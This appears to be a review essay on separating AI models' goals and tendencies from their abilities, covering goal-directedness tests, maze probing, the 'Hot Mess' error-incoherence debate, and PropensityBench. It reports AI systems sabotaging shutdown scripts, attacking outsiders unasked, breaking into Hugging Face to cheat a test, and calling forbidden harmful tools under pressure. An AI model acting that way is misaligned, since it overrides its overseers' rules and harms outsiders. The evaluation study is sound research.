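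What we infer about a system's goal depends heavily on what we assume about its mistakes. Suppose we assume that the ticket assistant makes the choice that suits its goal nine times out of ten. Ten expensive tickets in a row are then 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times more probable if its goal is to spend than if its goal is to save. But if the booking website lists each price beside the wrong train, an assistant that is competently trying to save will buy the more expensive ticket every time, and the calculation will strongly favour the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore hope to find minimal assumptions that are stronger than a preference for simplicity but weaker than the assumption that all mistakes are random.

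The paper's appendix considers looking at how the agent reaches its decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as if he has that pair, and Alice calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't have the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he does.

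If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, which would suggest that she wants money. If it instead estimated her chance from Bob's manner and called when that chance was below half, that would suggest she wants Bob to win. But these inferences work only if we can tell that a particular part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, which is difficult because the variables in a brain are not labelled.

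### Fixing the goal and measuring ability separately

Researchers who test AI systems have an option that is rarely available with people. They can state a goal, score the system against it, and measure the necessary abilities in separate tests. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used this approach to measure *goal-directedness*, which they define as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

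GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

Here R_π is the total score a policy π earns on the task, and E is the average over many runs. The policy π₀ chooses actions at random. The maximum is the best average score any policy could achieve with the model's level of ability. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. A result above 1 means the researchers misjudged the model's abilities.

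The models worked in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Information Gathering** | Find the two tallest blocks by measuring and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
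| **Cognitive Effort** | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| **Plan and Execute** | Do the same, then build the towers | The abilities for Cognitive Effort, plus building a given arrangement |
| **Combined** | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

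Plan and Execute made building harder by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserting irrelevant Wikipedia passages into 20% of the replies.

To predict a model's score on Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of single blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task. In each attempt, they added errors drawn from that record to the true heights and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest.

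A calculation with three blocks of 9, 8 and 7 cm shows how the measure works. The best two-block tower is 17 cm high, and a random choice gives 16 cm on average. With the noise used in the experiment, a model that measures each block ten times almost always picks the right pair. A model that measures each block once picks it about 81% of the time, and its towers average 16.78 cm.

Suppose a model takes ten readings of a block when its only task is to estimate the block's height, but only one reading of each block when it has to build a tower. Based on its abilities, its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16.78 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16.78 − 16) / (17 − 16) = 0.78. A second model takes one reading per block in both tasks. Its towers also average 16.78 cm, but that is the height expected from its abilities, so its goal-directedness is 1.

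Something similar happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Combined task. It measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not, and built a poor arrangement. It was capable of more care, because in an Information Gathering run with four blocks it took ten readings, eight of them on the two tallest blocks, and built the best possible tower.

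Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were small enough that they might be due to chance.

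The results also separated goal-directedness from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least in the blocks environment.

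Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on Information Gathering improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its abilities predicted.

A model might do poorly on a long task because it loses track of what it is doing, which would be inability rather than lack of effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one by one within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation usually did not explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

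This method avoids the theorem's assumptions that the goal is unknown and that any planner is possible, because the experimenters supply the goal and the separate tests limit how incompetent the planner can be. But it assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a short task as on a long one. A model that was equally careless on every task would appear fully goal-directed but not very capable. The method also assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that the models almost always did, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

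A low score shows that a model is not making full use of its abilities for the supplied goal, but not what it is doing instead. For instance, if developers trained it to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement could be a skilful way of pursuing that goal. A high score isn't evidence of good character. Everitt and colleagues point out that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI system to use unethical or unsafe means to reach a long-term goal.

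### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model that makes mistakes because it misunderstands its surroundings may be doing its best to achieve the given goal and still get a low score. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to identify such cases by examining a model's internal activity as well as its actions. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to reach a goal square in mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares.

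The researchers had first hidden most of the maze until the model explored it. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking kept backtracking and walking towards known dead ends. This made it hard to distinguish weak ability from weak pursuit of the goal, so the researchers showed the model the whole maze instead. Even then, the model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes became larger and the walls denser. Someone judging only by behaviour could mistake this decline for weaker pursuit of the goal.

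Arghal and colleagues therefore altered the mazes without changing their difficulty, by rotating, reflecting and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance. This is evidence that the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than to an accidental feature, such as the goal being on the right.

The model was less reliable when the maze contained something that looked like a goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key placed on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training data to associate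 keys with progress in games.

These experiments use extra situations, but the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. Someone could still describe the detour to the key as either pursuit of a second goal or a planning mistake. The altered mazes add the assumption that a rotated maze requires the same ability as the original, so a difference in performance would need some other explanation.

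Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small neural network used to extract information from another model's internal activity. For each square of the maze, the probe predicted whether the model represented it as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position. It was right about 70% of the time. In the resulting map, the goal and the model's position were often spread over several neighbouring squares.

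The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded one. Those moves may have been sensible given where the model represented the goal. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, though, because there are only four directions and at least one is right on any map. Across all its moves, the model also matched the decoded map less often than the real maze (82.5% compared with about 87%).

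The theorem covers only outward behaviour, whereas probing looks inside the model, as reading Alice's algorithm would. Probing also runs into the problem of unlabelled variables, since a probe can find information about the goal that the model never uses in choosing its moves. The researchers tested whether the model used this information by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model's position had moved. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and at particular points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of point in the text where the probe had read its map, had no effect.

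## Consistent errors and random errors

Probing requires access to a model's internal activity. Researchers without that access can give the model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal would repeatedly cause the same bad outcome, while a "hot mess", which pursues no stable goal, would fail differently from one attempt to the next.

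Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. His evidence was a small survey. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The 2026 paper reports this survey again and adds measurements of AI models.

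### Splitting the error

Statisticians often split the error of a prediction into bias and variance. Usually the variance is how much the predictions would change if someone retrained the model. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and look at how much its results change when it repeats a task. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the intended one, and *variance* is the spread of results around that average:

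error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of tasks:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

The measure is 0 if the model repeats the same errors every time, and 1 if its average result is right and all its errors are random.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Model A succeeds in 80% of its attempts at each of ten tasks, so its average score is 0.8. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model B always succeeds at eight of the tasks and always fails at the other two. Its squared bias is 0 on the eight tasks and 1 on the other two, an average of 0.20, and its variance is 0.

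| | Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| **Model B** | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

On pass-or-fail tasks like these, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would succeed if it tried the task from a randomly chosen failure once more. Trying again would fix 80% of A's failures and none of B's.

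The measure therefore depends on ability. If A's accuracy improves from 80% to 90% on every task, its variance falls from 0.16 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f).

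Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is its average answer. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second is the variance. A version with squared distances gave similar results.

### The experiments

The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of models with public weights and up to 32 billion parameters. They repeated some comparisons with two other open families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

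| Task | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| **GPQA and MMLU** | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU) | Choosing a wrong answer |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Fixes 500 real software problems, with up to an hour and 250 messages for each | Failing the automatic tests of the code |
| **Safety questions** | Says, for example, how it feels about being disconnected | Departing from the answer labelled as safe |
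| **Synthetic optimiser** | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Ending up away from that point |

The language models made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the averages over all the questions settled after about 30 attempts, though the values for single questions did not necessarily do so.

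The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. For the Qwen3 models on GPQA, this relationship was almost the same at every size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question into two groups, those with longer than median reasoning and the rest. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning.

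*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that this could still be due to the questions. A long argument can make a case for more of the options than a short one, which may make only one or two look plausible. There is also evidence against the idea that long reasoning itself makes errors more random. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models became more accurate, and error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Perhaps when models are unsure, they both reason for longer and change their answers more.

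The results on model size were mixed. The researchers ranked the difficulty of MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell faster on the hardest questions. Gemma 3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions also became less consistent with size, but Llama 3's did not.

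Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. But ensembling is of little use for an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder, because the agent can't repeat them and average the results.

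In the synthetic optimiser experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. However, these models always chose the most likely next digit, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same result. The variance comes from differences between starting points. A model that made the same error whenever it started from one side would therefore add to the variance, even though its behaviour was repeatable.

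### Whether larger models are really less consistent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data and disputed the result on size. They began with invented answers to a three-option question. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, the highest possible, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

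The KL version behaves this way because it averages with a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together. When each answer is a single letter, this puts almost all the weight on the most common letter. If that letter is right, the bias is close to zero, and every error counts as variance, however rare errors are. Squared distances don't avoid the problem, since the same two models would get 0.89 and 0.11 with pass-or-fail scoring.

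Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts. Two hypothetical models, each making ten attempts at ten questions, show how this ratio can change as models improve.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Success rate on the other questions | 70% | 90% |
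| Attempts that depart from its usual answer | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong attempts | 58 | 19 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The large model departs from its usual answer half as often as the small model, but its error-incoherence is higher because it has learned to answer three questions that the small model always got wrong.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the real data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. For each model family, they used the 20% of MMLU questions that the largest model reasoned about longest. All four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three open families, and the same was true on GPQA.

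The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models make fewer random errors overall, but in some cases random errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Hägele and colleagues deliberately measured this share rather than the number of errors. If consistent errors disappear first because larger models know more, a rising share of random errors is a by-product of growing ability and would not show that larger models are worse at pursuing goals.

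### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues link bias to misalignment, but a model can also make the same mistake every time because it lacks some knowledge or skill. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They ran each model repeatedly on every version and took the majority answer, which removes most random errors.

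One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model set to reason briefly, about 82% of the failures on this problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. It repeated such errors across many attempts, so they would count as bias, but there is no reason to think it was trying to produce the number 12.

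In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM makes the same objection to the synthetic optimiser. The smaller models had a large bias because they couldn't follow the algorithm for long, so the bias isn't evidence of what they were disposed to pursue. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that a lack of ability could cause a propensity. That is true if "propensity" means any regular pattern of behaviour. But a developer who finds a regular error still needs to know whether the model could have avoided it, and the size of the bias doesn't show that.

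Bias also depends on which result the researchers choose as the target. When the CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin to the end of the level, it makes a consistent error if the target is the coin and no error if the target is the end. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets for this reason. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could no longer measure bias. They could only represent each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and measure how spread out the lists were.

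They also divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks but worry that it could dominate in systems with badly chosen rewards. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about reward hacking, one of the main ways a capable model might consistently do the wrong thing.

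### Random errors with a goal

An inconsistent error can do great harm. Hägele and colleagues cite a coding tool that wiped a software company's database in 2025 as an example of a failure that seems to serve no coherent goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents and don't claim that they are safe. It is less clear that errors which vary between runs serve no goal.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outsiders in 29.2% of AISI's runs. If the chance of a completed attack had been the same in every scenario, its squared bias would be 0.292² = 0.085 and its variance 0.292 × 0.708 = 0.207, giving an error-incoherence of 0.71. By this measure most of the error is random, yet each completed attack was a long series of steps towards one result. Rarer misbehaviour looks even more random, and a model that attacked outsiders in 1% of runs would have an error-incoherence of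 0.99.

An author's reply to RobertM's post, in the same LessWrong discussion, distinguishes two kinds of consistency. The paper measured whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, but did not study whether the errors within one attempt fit together. An agent needs the second kind to carry out a harmful plan.

A model's choices can also vary for good reasons. A commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to randomise, because a predictable player is easy to beat. Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority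 over finishing the task.

Most of the benchmark questions have a single right answer, so this objection matters mainly for the safety questions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switches between two answers on almost every attempt, in an example Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance. The model might have conflicting tendencies, or it might have no settled view and be forced to pick a letter.

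To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and let models reply in their own words. They asked each question 20 times and used another AI model to group the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4.

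That model had also become worse at school mathematics, so its inconsistency might partly reflect lost ability. Another version, fine-tuned on harmless-looking personal details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, scored 95% on the mathematics test, against 94% for the original GPT-4.1, but was still less consistent than ordinary models. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, and was equally likely to name Hitler when users asked who they themselves were. Training can therefore produce erratic unwanted behaviour without any measured loss of mathematical ability.

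*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that erratic failures have several causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information about a danger, or understand the situation and still make the wrong choice. To test for the first cause, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction. The post predicts that losing track of instructions will be the most common cause, but gives no experimental results.

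Inconsistency across attempts can still make a system less dangerous. One of the paper's authors argued in a later reply to RobertM that a model's bad behaviour is less likely to add up over time if its unwanted goal changes from one run to the next. Inconsistency is also a useful warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten attempts at the same question, and inconsistency predicted failure.

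### The change of term

The original paper used "incoherence" for what is now called "error-incoherence". RobertM objected that this could lead readers to confuse a ratio with the everyday idea of a muddled agent. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same output to every question is perfectly coherent. A model that errs extremely rarely but at random is highly incoherent, and RobertM asked why that incoherence should reassure anyone about the model's goals.

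An author agreed that the word had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In the same reply, the author accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for AI far more intelligent than people. The authors then changed the term throughout the paper, although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website still has the old one. They also revised their blog post about the paper, which had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents and now calls them "a piece of evidence". The later reply included an apology for the blog post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper, and a defence of the paper.

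The new term is more accurate, but the paper still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". That prediction goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters and the software tasks had a one-hour limit. The author who defended the paper argued that trends in small systems often continue in much larger ones. This argument is reasonable for the effect of reasoning length, which appeared in every setting, but weaker for model size, where the trend varied with question difficulty and the measure used.

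More recent agents have also kept to a goal over long and complicated tasks. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and obtained help with their test. That incident doesn't contradict the whole paper, since Hägele and colleagues say that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

### What repeated attempts can separate

Consistent and random errors can each come from inability or from unwanted behaviour.

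| | Inability | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Same error each time** | A model keeps miscalculating two sevenths of a number | The CoinRun agent runs past the moved coin |
| **Different results each time** | A chatbot that does not know when a bridge opened guesses a different year each time | GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in some runs and not in others |

Error-incoherence separates the rows of this table but not the columns. A developer can use it to judge whether trying again or taking a vote is likely to help. It also provides some evidence about capability, because a model that sometimes succeeds at a difficult task must have some ability to do it. A success on a four-option question is weaker evidence, since a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

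This evidence does not fit easily with the link between bias and misalignment. Under the Codex criterion, a failure counts as misalignment only if the model could have produced the wanted result. Success on other attempts helps show that it could. A model that fails every time may be unable to produce the result, unless another test rules that out.

To find out whether a failure comes from the model's disposition, researchers have to change the situation as well as repeat it. AISI did this by adding an explicit rule to Astra's instructions. Thirty more runs with the original instructions would have given a better estimate of how often Astra attacked, but not shown that a clearer rule could prevent most of the attacks.

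## Measuring a tendency while holding ability fixed

AISI's count of completed attacks on outsiders depended on both willingness and skill. Researchers can keep skill from affecting such measurements by asking questions too easy for skill to matter, giving the model a simulated version of an ability it lacks, or comparing the same model's behaviour in slightly different situations.

### Easy questions and a two-sided curve

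Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapt a method that psychologists use to score exams. *Item response theory* treats the result of each question, or item, as depending on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Estimating the two separately lets an examiner compare people who answered different questions. A common formula is

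P(success) = S(a(θ − b)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success changes with θ − b. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a slope of 1, the chance is 88% for someone two points above the difficulty and 12% for someone two points below it. The chance of success never falls as ability increases.

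A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best for anyone trying to maximise average winnings. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would go for the $500. The researchers therefore give each item a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

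P(success) = A × S(a′(θ − l)) × S(a′(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean caution, so the acceptable range includes a lot of recklessness but only a little excess caution.

A and a′ correct the plain product of two curves, which can be too low even at its peak. If the limits are −1 and 1 and the slope a is 1, the product peaks at about 0.53, so even a model at the midpoint would fail nearly half the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted a narrow interval to make a model less likely to succeed by happening to have the right tendency, without lowering the maximum chance of success. They made the curves steeper for narrow intervals by setting a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the distance between the limits. They then set A = 1/S(a′r)², which makes the chance of success exactly 1 at the midpoint.

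For limits of −1 and 1 and a base slope of 1, r is 1, a′ is about 2.72 and A is about 1.14. The chance of success falls quickly once the tendency passes a limit:

| Strength of tendency (θ) | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.07 |

The results for −1 and −2 are the same as for 1 and 2. Ideally, the chance at each limit would be 0.50, to match the ability curve. When the base slope is 1, the value furthest from this is 0.57.

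If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve always equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability. So in this framework, an ability is a trait that a system cannot have too much of. Some tendencies are also one-sided. For example, a model cannot have too little inclination to attack outsiders, so an item about that would have no lower limit, and its formula would be the ability curve in reverse. The shape of the curve therefore cannot show whether a failure comes from a disposition or from inability.

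The researchers wrote easy questions to rule out inability, about 250 for each of four tendencies. These were a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, introversion or extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Each question has three options. Two appeal to opposite extremes, and a model at either extreme would never pick the third.

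In one example, a model has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model that fails the first kind of question but passes the second probably has a mild preference for red. The researchers estimate the model's preference, θ, as the value that makes its observed successes and failures most probable.

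GPT-4.1 set the limits by reading each question and applying a written scale from −3 to 3, whereas exam boards usually work out difficulty from the results of many test-takers. A model's score therefore doesn't depend on which other models took the test, but does depend on GPT-4.1's judgement.

The researchers tested twelve models, ten from six families with public weights (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1). They ran each model without a system prompt and with seven prompts that pushed it towards one extreme or the other by different amounts. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. However, Nemotron hardly responded to prompts about introversion (0.12), and one version of Qwen 3 responded erratically to prompts about risk (0.41).

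### Predicting success on other tasks

Success on ordinary tasks also depends on ability, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether information about tendencies still helps to predict it. They trained a statistical program to predict whether a model would get each question right, based on how much the question demanded of 18 abilities, and then added the tendencies the question called for as inputs. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

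One test used 360 questions about short passages. Half had no answer in the passage, and the right response to those was to say so. Adding the demand for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond what one knows) raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral prompt. The gain was about the same for models prompted to hold back or to overreach.

The other test used six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not been trained on, adding three tendencies improved its score for 10 of 12 models, by an average of 0.019. When it had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the program can learn the quirks of a familiar benchmark from its training data, so information about tendencies helps only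 when the benchmark is new.

These results show that ability demands leave out something that affects success. The paper's abstract presents them as evidence that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the program's extra information described the questions, not the models' measured tendencies. The results therefore do not establish that a model which scores 2 for caution on the easy questions will be cautious elsewhere.

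A larger problem is that most of the tendencies in the experiment were artificially induced by prompts. A model that behaves recklessly because its prompt says to is following instructions, which is itself an ability, so the measurement can again confuse ability with tendency. For example, Llama 3.2's score for ultracrepidarianism stayed negative even with prompts that encouraged it, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was unable to follow the prompts or was resisting them.

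The scores without a system prompt are more informative about the models themselves. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for caution, which is extremely reckless, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. But a model might also choose badly between gambles because it cannot work out that half of $30 is more than $10. Asking it only to calculate the average payoffs would show whether the questions are easy enough for it.

### Supplying the dangerous ability

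Easy questions are of little use for measuring tendencies that show only in difficult acts, such as designing a chemical weapon. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model simulated tools that appear to do the difficult part for it.

Each scenario gives the model a task in a simulated workplace and two tools for completing it. According to the instructions, both tools achieve the same result. One is safe, and the other uses a dangerous capability. The instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would cause. The model needs no skill in weapons chemistry, for example, to use such a tool, because the simulation only records the call.

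Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies in another system. If the model gives up or uses all its 12 turns, it gets a message that makes the task seem more urgent. The senders of these twelve messages rise in seniority, from automatic notifications to executives or board members. Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, a shortage of resources, threats to the model itself, offers of greater power, or weaker oversight. The run ends as soon as the model uses the harmful tool, and the propensity score is the percentage of runs in which this happens.

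The benchmark has 979 scenarios and 6,648 tools. Combining each scenario with each of the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, chemical weapons and *self-proliferation*, which includes a system copying itself, gathering resources and dominating other systems. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 people with relevant expertise reviewed them.

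| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| **o4-mini** | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| **o3-mini** | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
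| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| **Qwen 3 8B** | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| **Average** | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that pressure greatly increases models' propensity to cause harm. But a run with pressure also gives the model more chances to use the harmful tool, because it can last for 13 rounds instead of one. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of runs without pressure. If it had the same chance in every round, it would use the tool at least once in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of 13-round runs, which is close to its actual score of 46.1%.

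Pressure may still have affected GPT-4o. More than 90% of its harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, although any reminder that the task was unfinished might have had the same effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the calculation predicts 39%, but the actual score was 77.8%, so extra chances alone are unlikely to explain the rise. Running the benchmark again with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of each increase came from pressure.

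### A harmless name for a harmful tool

The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret, because the researchers changed the name but kept the pressure, the number of rounds and the tool's function the same. For example, they renamed "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". Although the instructions still forbade the tool and described the damage it would do, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and the average rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

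Renaming a tool does not make it harder or easier to use, so a difference in ability cannot explain this. Sehwag and colleagues call it *shallow alignment*, meaning that the models partly rely on alarming words to recognise harm instead of considering the consequences. Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain it either, because the models answered no in over 99% of scenarios when asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools. As with Mythos 5, though, a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model was considering the rule when it acted.

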